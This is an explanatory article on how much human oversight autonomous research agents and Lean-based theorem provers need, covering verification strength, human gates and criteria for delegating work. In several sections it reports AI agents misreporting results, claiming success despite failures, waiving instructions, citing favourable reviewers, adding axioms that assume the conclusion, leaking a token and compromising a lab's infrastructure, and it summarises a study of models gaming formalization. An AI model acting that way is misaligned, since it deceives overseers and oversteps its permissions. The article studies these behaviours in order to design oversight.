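# How much human oversight autonomous research agents and automated theorem provers need

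## Research agents, theorem provers and the points where people step in

A research agent is an AI system that carries out one or more stages of a research project and chooses its own next steps. It may search the literature, write and run code, analyse data or draft a paper. A theorem prover here means an AI system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Both now run mostly on large language models and can work unattended for hours or days. People still have to decide what these systems work on, what they may access or change, and whether to trust their results.

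*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as a system that chooses its own next action within at least one stage of the research. The system may only propose hypotheses, or it may go all the way from an idea to a manuscript. A chatbot that answers a series of questions is not an agent under this definition if a person chooses every question.

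### From a dataset to a report

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a full run of the research agent of the same name, from the company Edison Scientific. The run began with data from an experiment in which neuroscientists activated a group of neurons that regulate body temperature in mice. The mice that cooled down as a result suffered smaller brain injuries than untreated mice, but mice that the experimenters kept warm did not benefit. Kosmos received the levels of metabolites (the small molecules of a cell's chemistry) in the brains of all three groups, and its objective was to identify which metabolic changes might explain the protection.

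Without anyone laying out the analysis for it, Kosmos checked that the groups were balanced, put the data on a logarithmic scale, and tested which metabolites differed most in the cooled mice. Nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, stood out. Their precursors had fallen while the finished molecules had risen, as one would expect if the cells were recycling old material. A literature search found earlier work on the same response to cold and lack of oxygen. Kosmos then tested whether the cells were instead making new nucleotides from scratch, found no strong correlation to support this, and wrote a report in favour of recycling. Every statement in a Kosmos report cites either a published paper or the notebook of code behind it.

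A trace is the stored record of a run, with the agent's actions, code, data and intermediate results. In an average run, Kosmos executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers, so a scientist will not read the whole trace to find the source of a sentence in the report. One response is the audit agent, a separate AI system that searches a trace to test the claims made from it. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) attach audit agents to their own research agent, so that a scientist can ask why the agent ran an analysis or have the auditor reproduce a result from the saved files.

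The mouse-brain objective is open-ended, meaning no automatic test can score success at it. Verifiable tasks, such as making a program faster or classifying withheld images more accurately, have such a test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that much of research is open-ended. An agent has no metric for deciding which hypotheses deserve attention, what evidence would settle a question, or when to abandon an approach and start over.

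### From a formal statement to a checked proof

Provers work with a proof assistant, software such as Lean or Rocq in which people write mathematics as code and the computer checks each logical step. Lean's official textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, distinguishes two ways a computer can help with a proof, finding one and verifying one that already exists. In the systems discussed here, the language model finds the proof and the proof assistant verifies it.

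*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) has an example small enough to read at a glance. The theorem says that if two natural numbers satisfy a = b, then b = a. With the proof still missing, it looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem symmetry_example (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  sorry
```

The first line is the formal statement, the theorem to be proved, written in the proof assistant's language. It introduces the two numbers, gives the name `h` to the assumption that they are equal, and puts the claim after the last colon. The word `sorry` stands in for a proof. In Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, a public set of test problems for provers, a person also writes the statement and leaves a `sorry`, which the solver has to replace.

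To do so, the prover reads the proof state, which lists what it may assume and what it still has to show. Here it replaces `sorry` with `exact h.symm`, which tells Lean to take the assumption `h` and swap its two sides. Lean expands that line into a proof term, a fully explicit version of the argument, and passes it to the kernel. On a harder theorem, the prover may repeat this many times, proposing a step, reading the new state or the error message, and trying again.

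The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that decides whether a proof is accepted. *What is the kernel?*, a chapter of an online guide to Lean's inner workings, explains that it is kept small because of what logicians call the de Bruijn criterion. If a simple program checks the finished proof, bugs in the software that searched for the proof do not matter. This is useful for AI provers, because a proof's validity does not depend on whether a language model reached it by guesswork, by imitation or after many failed attempts. Lean's kernel is also simple enough that outside developers have written their own versions, so a cautious user can check one proof with several different kernels.

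The kernel checks whether the inferences are valid, not whether the statement expresses what its writer intended. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns readers to keep these two questions separate. If the person typing the example had mistakenly written `a = a` after the last colon, the kernel would also accept a proof of that trivial statement. If they had accidentally added a second assumption, that a and b are different, it would contradict the first. Because anything follows from a contradiction, the kernel would then correctly accept a proof of any conclusion.

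Formalization translates ordinary mathematics into a form that a proof assistant can check. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful translation as one that preserves the meaning of the informal source. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) names the failure to do this, and stresses that a statement can be well formed and provable and still be wrong. The risk is slight for a simple equation between two numbers. But a statement from current research may depend on a long chain of definitions, and an error in any of them changes what the theorem means without invalidating the proof.

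A simpler worry is that the prover might alter the statement and prove an easier one. Lean's comparator addresses this by checking a submitted proof against a trusted copy of the formal statement, using one or more kernels. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, acceptance guarantees that the submission proves the same statement, with no axioms beyond those the user permits. A person still has to make sure the trusted copy is right.

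### Before, during and after the run

People can supervise either kind of system at three points, and the labour involved is quite different at each.

People set the question, the permissions and the budget before the run. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, asks the researcher for a question with its hypotheses and evaluation criteria, the tools and data needed to study it, and any earlier work, including failed attempts. The agent replies with clarifying questions and a plan, and starts only when the researcher approves. That approval is a human gate, a point in a workflow that the agent cannot pass until a person agrees. The guide's setup limits the agent's permissions with a sandbox, an environment that isolates the agent's actions from the rest of the computer. Budgets can cap time,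 money or effort. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent six days and $3,000 of model usage. Queen and colleagues set separate limits on how many queries the agent may make per hypothesis and how many rounds of hypotheses it may pursue.

In the mouse-brain run, oversight at this point consisted of supplying a dataset and a stated objective. For the symmetry theorem, people supply the formal statement, a list of the axioms the proof may use and a limit on computing time. The theorem's specification is far tighter because any proof that meets it is correct, whereas a report could address the request to explain the protection and still be poor.

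During the run people can monitor, approve and steer. An intervention is any human input after a run has started that changes what the agent does, so redirecting the next experiment counts but watching a log does not. Kosmos ran the mouse-brain analysis without any interventions, and the scientist was involved only at the start and the end. Queen and colleagues' DiscoveryAgent can stop at a gate between rounds of work, where it proposes new hypotheses and waits for the scientist. The scientist can accept a hypothesis, edit it, send it back with comments or replace it, and can attach standing guidance, such as to avoid causal language. The agent then works alone until the next gate.

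The mouse-brain run shows where such a gate could have helped. Mitchener and colleagues note that the data held only the level of each metabolite at one moment. Deciding whether cells recycle nucleotides or build new ones requires measuring how fast material flows through each pathway. A biochemist reviewing the work after the first round might have pointed this out, and the agent could have spent its remaining effort on a question the data could answer.

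*OpenProver* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a theorem prover that also allows intervention, with an interactive mode in which a person watches the search and redirects it. The stakes are lower than with research agents, because a prover that follows an unproductive line of search wastes time and computing, but the kernel will still reject any invalid proof.

Verification follows the run. For the theorem, this means running the kernel or the comparator and then rereading the statement for its meaning. For the mouse-brain report, it means following a citation to its notebook, rerunning the code, and then judging whether the analysis was the right one for the claim, which a rerun cannot settle. *AIProver* (2026) describes a similar division within mathematics, in which Lean mechanically certifies that a formal proof is well formed and a judge decides whether the formal theorem states exactly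 the original one.

### How strong is the check?

How much of this supervision a project needs depends mainly on how well the final result can be checked. A strong check will reject bad work, so human attention during the run mostly saves money. If the check is weak, later steps can build on an early mistake, which may be buried under several layers of reasonable-looking analysis in the final report. Someone then has to catch the mistake during the run or search for it afterwards.

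Ding and colleagues rank the available checks by soundness (whether passing the check means that the claim is true) and resistance to gaming (whether a system can pass without getting the thing right). Their order, strongest first, is as follows.

| | Check | Typical use | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof assistant | Theorem proving | The formal statement may not mean what its author intended |
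| 2 | Executable tests | Software, prediction on withheld data | A correct number can come from a wrong mechanism |
| 3 | Physical experiment or simulator | Automated laboratories | The interpretation of the measurement |
| 4 | Citation of a source | Literature reviews | The source may not support the claim |
| 5 | Stand-in score, often from another model | Agents that optimise an internal metric | The score can rise while quality does not |
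| 6 | Judgement of a human expert | Joint work by people and AI | The expert can be misled, or see only the surface |
| 7 | Agreement among AI agents | Teams of agents | Agents built on one model share its blind spots |
| 8 | The model's own opinion | Language models as judges | The model may favour its own output |

The order reflects how independent each check is of the system under test. A check is worth more when that system cannot write it, influence it or share its errors, so a debate among several copies of one model ranks near the bottom.

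Ding and colleagues rank human experts sixth, below a stand-in score. This makes sense on the two properties they chose, since people tire and can be persuaded, but it is not a ranking of usefulness. Tests and kernels check only narrow properties, which somebody had to choose. It takes judgement to decide whether a comparison is fair, whether a result matters and whether a formal statement is faithful, and the strongest check on the list depends directly on the last of these.

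A single project usually draws on several ranks at once. In the mouse-brain report, rerunning a notebook can confirm that a metabolite rose, and the cited papers can support the link to cold, but the recycling explanation rests on expert judgement until somebody measures the flow of material directly. It makes more sense to ask how well each claim can be checked than to assign one level of trust to the whole report or to the agent. Several numbered scales of autonomy exist, but they grade the system rather than its individual claims.

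Permissions are an exception, because checking the result does not show what the system did to the computer along the way. The Lean Language Reference notes that Lean code can perform arbitrary actions when it runs, so a prover needs a sandbox even if the kernel checks every proof.

### From the Robot Scientist to present agents

Automated research is older than language models, and the early systems had built-in checks. Ding and colleagues trace it to the Robot Scientist programme, which in 2004 joined hypothesis, experiment and interpretation into one automatic loop for yeast genetics. Its successor Adam became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own in 2009, and Eve extended the approach to finding new uses for existing drugs in 2015. These machines tested their hypotheses on real organisms and logged each one in a form others could inspect. In mathematics, Leonardo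 de Moura launched the Lean theorem prover at Microsoft Research in 2013. Later automated laboratories included a mobile robot chemist that searched for better photocatalysts in 2020, and from 2023 language models began to plan such experiments. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof, together with its geometry system, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with the help of formal verification. The same year, Sakana AI's system The AI Scientist took on entire machine-learning projects. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes its stages as generating an idea, running experiments, writing the manuscript and submitting it to an automated reviewer. That reviewer is a language model, whereas the Robot Scientist tested its hypotheses on yeast. Kosmos, in 2025, linked its statements to code or literature and left readers to judge them, and DiscoveryAgent,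 in November 2026, also let scientists step in between rounds.

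## Deciding which work to hand over, and for how long

Evidence from 2026 suggests that how far a research agent gets alone depends more on the kind of task than on its length. Agents do well, sometimes better than experts, when a test shows whether they have succeeded, but much worse when part of the job is deciding what counts as success.

### Work that comes with a test

Kirgis and colleagues list several verifiable tasks on which agents have outperformed human experts, such as improving the training of a small language model. Anthropic's agents also did well on an AI safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, two human researchers made modest progress on it in about a week, while the agents came close to solving it in a little over 800 cumulative hours.

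Kirgis and colleagues class this project as verifiable, though the article presents it as open-ended. Their classification seems right, because the stronger model's performance serves as a score. People had picked the problem, and the agents could try one idea after another and keep whatever raised the score.

Sometimes an existing program can supply the test. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight such projects, mostly in biology. In one, a team used agents to rebuild STAR, a program that finds where short stretches of genetic sequence belong in a genome. The original has more than 20,000 lines of C and C++, and nobody actively maintains it. The team ran both versions on 10,000 yeast sequences, and the results matched for more than 99.8% of them. This shows that the copy is faithful, but not that STAR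 itself is correct. Across the eight projects, the agents could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, and much of the human effort moved from writing code to verifying it.

### Two research questions without a test

Kirgis and colleagues studied what happens when no score exists. They distrust one existing method, submitting machine-written papers to a conference, because acceptance decisions are inconsistent and a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run.

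Their alternative is the shadow evaluation, in which the organisers give an agent the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public. They then ask the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first is about whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits, each adjustable by changing the model's weights. The second is about an alarm that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The authors phrased the research questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, software that lets a model use tools and start subagents. Each had six days, $3,000 of model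 credits, graphics processors, a virtual machine and access to the open web.

People intervened three times, without changing the direction of the research. They patched an OpenClaw bug that crashed sessions, extended the original 120-hour deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable rewrite of both papers.

The authors rejected both papers. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the tabular paper 1, the lowest score. Africa thought the methodological choices were bizarre and made after the fact. Nguyen objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal existed.

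The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, used hundreds of hours of processor time on real experiments, repaired crashing machines and typeset complete papers. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, but this did not happen. Both authors found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas, and the trouble started when those ideas ran into difficulty.

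Kirgis and colleagues group the agents' failures into five types. The agents had poor judgement about what makes research publishable, and tested ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic data before dropping them. They did not respond creatively to flaws in their designs. They rarely backtracked: the tabular agent discarded six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never looked for a new one, though it had more than a hundred hours left. They managed resources badly, spending only $1,130 and $1,235 according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. They also lost track of instructions. Both papers broke the page limit, which alone would have disqualified them at NeurIPS.

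A subagent reviewed each draft, seeing only the paper itself and a review form, and the agents could also consult three outside AI reviewing tools. In about fifteen rounds, the subagent never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made, including that a few failed signals didn't support a general conclusion. But it listed the fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

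These AI reviews were also too lenient, mostly returning "weak reject" where the experts rejected outright. It is unknown whether the AI reviewers can tell good work from bad, because neither paper deserved acceptance and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and logged model calls and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Subagents had invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team estimates that its log analysis took over a hundred hours.

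To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, the team gave the tabular question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This agent found a real dataset, where the first had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. It failed in much the same ways, except that it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for testing its chosen solution at scale or writing it up.

Two papers and five runs, including two pilots, are too few to estimate a success rate. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Some of the core team are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they disclose as a possible bias. The task also required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had failed, which may have encouraged the negative findings. Still, the failures recurred with a second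 model and different software, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

The models tested are a more serious limitation. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the study describes agents in mid-2026 and may understate what current ones can do. The researchers plan more runs on more papers with newer models.

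### Other attempts at whole projects

An earlier case study, *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), ran into trouble sooner, during the engineering. It put four machine-learning ideas through a chain of six agents that planned and reviewed the work, while Claude Code wrote the software. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper on why a plausible way to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) does not work. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI first authors, accepted that paper and 47 others out of 254 valid submissions.

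Trehan and Chopra also identify six failure modes. The agents fell back on habits from their training data, for example installing outdated software libraries against explicit instructions. They also drifted from the plan under pressure. When one training run proved slow, the agent replaced the planned method, which was the point of the project, with a simpler standard one. The agents forgot earlier decisions as sessions grew longer, and they announced success despite obvious failures. They also knew too little about the field and had weak taste in designing experiments. The agents in the shadow evaluations, running on later models, had mostly overcome the engineering problems and tended to retreat from bold claims, but they were still weak at judging what was worth testing.

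The successful paper depended on people more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Trehan and Chopra chose the four ideas after consulting the researchers who wrote the papers those ideas drew on. They stopped most of the failing experiments themselves and edited the final text to tone down overoptimistic claims.

In all these projects, people posed the research question or at least reviewed it. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, let the agent choose the question too. The instructions specified only a broad area, societal problems that open data could help to study. The agent, running gpt-6.1-sol, listed candidate questions, screened them for known pitfalls, sent its top five to another model for criticism, and chose one. It then had up to twelve hours to run experiments on a laptop and draft a paper. A reviewer model from a different family reran the work before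 the agent revised it.

All five reported runs produced a finished paper without research advice from a person. The reviewer reproduced the numbers in every first draft, so the problems were mainly in interpretation. In one run, the agent tested whether satellite data helped to match wetlands with similar water patterns. Randomly shuffled satellite data produced changes as large as the real data did, but the agent still presented the effect as a finding in the abstract, ignoring a rule it had written beforehand. It withdrew the claim after the review.

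Two outside AI reviewers gave the final papers average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. They judged the papers roughly good enough for a workshop, but almost never for the main track of a leading conference. In 19 of 20 reviews, they found the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. No human expert graded the papers, so the scores are not evidence of whether these agents would have done better than those in the shadow evaluations. These agents also had an easier assignment in one respect, because they could reject any question that looked infeasible.

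Even when the agents chose the research question, the person who wrote their instructions influenced the choice. During development, while the instructions named computer science as the field, most of the agents' candidate questions concerned computer systems, AI models and their tools, or research practice. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence about societal problems, and 14 of the next 15 candidates concerned society or the environment. Other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, so the added sentence may not explain the whole shift. In the final runs the agents kept returning to the same few data sources, and four of the five papers used the same kind of satellite data. Someone who wants an agent to explore a field widely should expect to have to direct it to do so.

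### What the laboratories count

The AI companies see many more tasks than any outside study can, but they measure supervision in different ways. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention.

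The November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October, the rate at which agents succeeded on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may reflect changes in what researchers chose to delegate. Success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that work that looks finished can still need substantial correction.

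Google DeepMind's figure seems to point the other way. The Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) summarises part of *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's October safety report on its new model. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Staff delegated 11.9% of changes entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. A person reviewed every change before release, including the fully delegated ones.

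The figures of 88% and "over half" don't show that Google's agents need more help than OpenAI's. OpenAI's September figure covers only successful tasks of a certain length that a researcher had already chosen to give an agent. Google's covers code changes in general, including those where an engineer preferred to do part of the work. A low rate of full delegation may therefore reflect habit, caution or company rules as well as the agent's ability. Because OpenAI's figure excludes failures, it understates how often unaided work goes wrong.

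Anthropic uses a different measure. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August. "Led" means that the model could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the tasks Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

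### Why a time horizon is not a safe running time

Another widely quoted measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time a task takes a person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The best models' horizons have grown quickly since METR introduced the measure in 2025, so a figure is of little use without its date and model.

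A model with a time horizon of eight hours fails half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours, so the horizon does not show how long the model can safely work unattended. The agent may need far less time than the person or far more, and few people would accept a 50% failure rate in work that nobody is going to check. The task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is much shorter. METR's measure also depends on tasks that can be scored, so it is a poor guide to open-ended research, and it does not account for how serious a failure would be or whether anybody would notice it.

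### Three questions before handing over

The decision depends first on whether an automatic test exists. If an agent succeeds on 35% of attempts, OpenAI's October rate for tasks of four to eight hours, three independent attempts would produce at least one success about 73% of the time (1 − 0.65³). Repeated attempts are worthwhile when a reliable test can identify the success. Without one, the researcher has three plausible results, of which about two are probably wrong. Real attempts also tend to share mistakes, as the shadow evaluations showed, so extra runs help less than the formula suggests.

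If there is no test, people may be able to build one for part of the work, as the STAR team did by keeping the old program for comparison. They should be wary of leaving the agent to build the test alone. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents succeeded only 29% of the time at building environments for training and evaluating the company's models.

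Whether to hand over a task also depends on whether the agent can pass the test without doing the job. In one of Trehan and Chopra's projects, the measured error was exactly zero, but the experiment was using a dummy signal in place of real rewards. It would have passed a test based only on the error. AI reviews are especially easy to game if the agent can consult several and quote the most favorable. The people responsible should therefore keep the deciding test out of the agent's reach and run it themselves.

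The last question is whether people can undo what the agent does. They can delete files in a sandbox, but they cannot recall an e-mail or restore a used-up laboratory sample. Data withheld for a final test also can no longer provide a fair test once the agent has tuned its method against them. Ordinary computing work can have lasting effects too. One agent in the shadow evaluations saved an access token in its code repository, where anyone able to read the code could have copied it. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks.

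The table applies these questions to some common tasks.

| Task | Automatic test | Can the agent game it? | Can people undo the work? | What to hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a fixed formal statement | Proof assistant | Hardly, if the statement is right | Yes, in a sandbox | The whole search |
| Rewrite an old analysis program | Comparison with the old version | Yes, if it knows all the test inputs | Yes, if the old version is kept | The whole rewrite, with some inputs withheld |
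| Improve predictions | Score on withheld data | Yes, if it can see the data or query the score repeatedly | Code yes, exposed test data no | The search, with a person running the final test |
| Explain a pattern in a dataset | None for the explanation | Not applicable | Yes, on a copy of the data | One round of analysis at a time |
| Use up samples or contact outsiders | Rarely | Varies | No | The preparation, with approval before each such action |

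When a task has a sound test and people can undo the work, the budget is the main limit on how long an agent can run. Anthropic's agents spent 11 days on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem under one researcher, and the check would have rejected an invalid proof however long they ran. Open-ended work needs a person much sooner. In the shadow evaluations, the personality agent planned about two days of exploration but settled on a method after five hours, and the tabular agent gave up on all its initial approaches within fourteen. A first human checkpoint within a few hours would have come before either agent abandoned its more ambitious ideas. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but the agents let a subagent waive the rule.

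## Stating the theorem so that the proof answers the right question

Leaving the whole proof search to a prover makes sense only if the formal statement is right, and a person still has to confirm that it is, especially when an AI system wrote it. The mathematician Terence Tao warns that a Lean proof can be worthless as a certificate if no Lean expert supervised the system that produced it. One danger he lists is a subtle error in the statement that makes the claim provable on a technicality.

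### How a statement can be true for the wrong reason

Suppose someone asks whether any real number has a reciprocal equal to zero. The answer is no. A plausible Lean version nevertheless has a one-line proof:

```
theorem zero_reciprocal : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

In words, there is a real number x such that 1/x = 0. The second line offers x = 0 as the example, and the command `simp` confirms that 1/0 = 0. This is not a bug. Lean's functions have to return a value for every input, so Mathlib, the community-built library behind most mathematics in Lean, sets division by zero to zero. The convention does no harm as long as the statement rules out zero where it matters:

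```
theorem zero_reciprocal_fixed : ∃ x : ℝ, x ≠ 0 ∧ 1 / x = 0 := by
  sorry
```

No proof can replace this `sorry`, because the statement is now false, and a prover can prove its negation instead. Checking the extreme cases by hand, here x = 0, exposes the original fault by showing whether the statement holds for a reason nobody intended.

A theorem is vacuously true if no object satisfies its assumptions. Catching this takes a different test, which is to exhibit one object that meets every assumption. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the library of the same name, a collection of formally stated problems that Google DeepMind maintains. One definition in the library was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial also has a coefficient for every power above its degree, and these are all zero, which is even. No polynomial could qualify, so any theorem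 about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true. A prover asked to show that x + 1 qualifies would have failed, and could have proved the opposite. The corrected definition covers only coefficients up to the degree.

Errors in translating a theorem into Lean can make it false or trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* uses the example that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. If the Lean version omits the condition that the set is nonempty, it is false, because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum. If it swaps the order of "there is" and "for every", it claims only that for each point there is some point where the function is at least as large, which is trivial because the two points can be the same.

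A false version of the theorem is less dangerous than a trivial one, because a prover will fail to prove the false version or will disprove it, and somebody will go back and check the statement. The prover will prove a trivial version at once. *Fyan* (2026), which presents a system for formalizing whole documents, points out that later work then imports the altered theorem and nobody checks it again.

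### How often translations go wrong

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI translations of mathematical statements into Lean compile and how often they keep the original meaning. Several AI systems translated 227 statements from four university textbooks. The main system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib, request drafts from a specialised translation model and read Lean's error messages. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled. Two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded each one against the original, and only 57.7% received at least 9 out of 10 from both.

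An expert read a random sample of 70 translations that the AI judges had accepted and agreed with 67 of those decisions. Three blinded reviewers read all 67 translations that had compiled but that the judges had rejected, and by majority found 54 wrong and 13 faithful. The judges were somewhat too strict. Correcting for both kinds of mistake gives a faithful rate of roughly 61%, about 26 points below the compile rate.

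One of the errors comes from a convention like the one for division by zero. The source states that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix, and implicitly assumes that the matrices are invertible. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every assumption in the Lean statement but doesn't contain the identity, so the statement is false. Gemini and one of the three human reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10.

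Zhang and colleagues also switched the agent's tools on and off. Giving it only Lean's error messages raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203, and the number the judges accepted from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but failed the judges rose from 9 to 76. An agent that keeps repairing a statement until Lean accepts it will often change its meaning, so a successful compile is a poor reason to stop.

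Newer models do much better on this material. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, as the only judge, accepted 83% for each. A further AI review attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors. Opus 5.5 did the first stage of that review, including on its own work, and nobody checked the accepted translations. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. Still, the improvement is large enough to change how far an AI judge's rejections can be trusted. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and misses 10% of bad ones. If 30% of translations are bad, 79% of its rejections are real errors. If 1% are bad, only 8% are, and a person checking the rejections will find eleven false alarms for each real error.

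Theorems from research mathematics remain harder to formalize, even for people. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers in one of the field's leading journals. The team included mathematicians with Lean experience and reviewed every statement in depth. Repeated audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in the formalizations of 11 papers. In seven others, the audits found assumptions missing from the published theorem itself, mostly trivial ones. One inequality, for example, fails when a certain quantity equals 1, because its logarithm is then zero. By October, nobody had reported another error since the dataset's release.

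Translations that AI could prove were often unfaithful too. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 statements that AI had translated and proved. An automatic check rated 73.6% as correct and non-trivial, but a hand audit of 45 examples suggested that only about 43% captured the original problem. AI translated one problem, whose answer is 129, into a Lean statement that only required some number to be greater than 125 and equal to 129. The 43% is a rough estimate because the audit had a single annotator.

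### Whether models exploit the gap

These errors could be honest mistakes, or a model could be distorting the statement to make the proof easier. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do the latter on 303 logic problems. Each problem gives premises in English and asks whether a conclusion follows. The model had to write the premises as Lean axioms and then prove the conclusion, prove its negation, or report that it could do neither. Kim and colleagues counted a translation as gaming if its errors allowed a proof that a faithful translation would not.

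Kim and colleagues let the model choose its answer in some runs. In others, they told it which answer to prove and ran each problem once in each direction, since faithful translations should permit at most one of the two proofs. A third version added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. The models mostly gave up instead of forcing a proof, reporting failure in 40% to 76% of the runs with a prescribed answer. Across all three versions, 124 compiled proofs led to a wrong answer, and an AI judge found the translation faithful in 95 of them. Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming.

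The results were less reassuring when they fixed the translation first and then asked the model for a proof. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, tending to do so after an earlier attempt at the proof had failed. In 59 of the 105 cases they analysed, it had assumed the conclusion. Comparing the code before and after the proof attempt immediately reveals the added axioms.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the fixed code, but some of its translations were wrong from the start. In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. No premise links Tokyo to those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were the conclusion, which made the proof trivial, and the AI judge missed the error. Both models are now old and the problems were short, so the study is weak evidence of how often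 a current prover would do this on research mathematics. It is still a reason to keep the approved statement where the prover can't change it and to run the comparator on the final submission.

### Faults in published problems and proofs

Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, audited proofs that the developers of well-known provers had released. Their software applies four checks:

1. It asks the kernel which axioms each proof relies on.
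2. It searches the code for banned tactics, meaning proof commands that the auditors do not trust.
3. It looks for a counterexample by trying to prove the statement's negation.
4. It scores how closely the formal statement matches the original problem in words.

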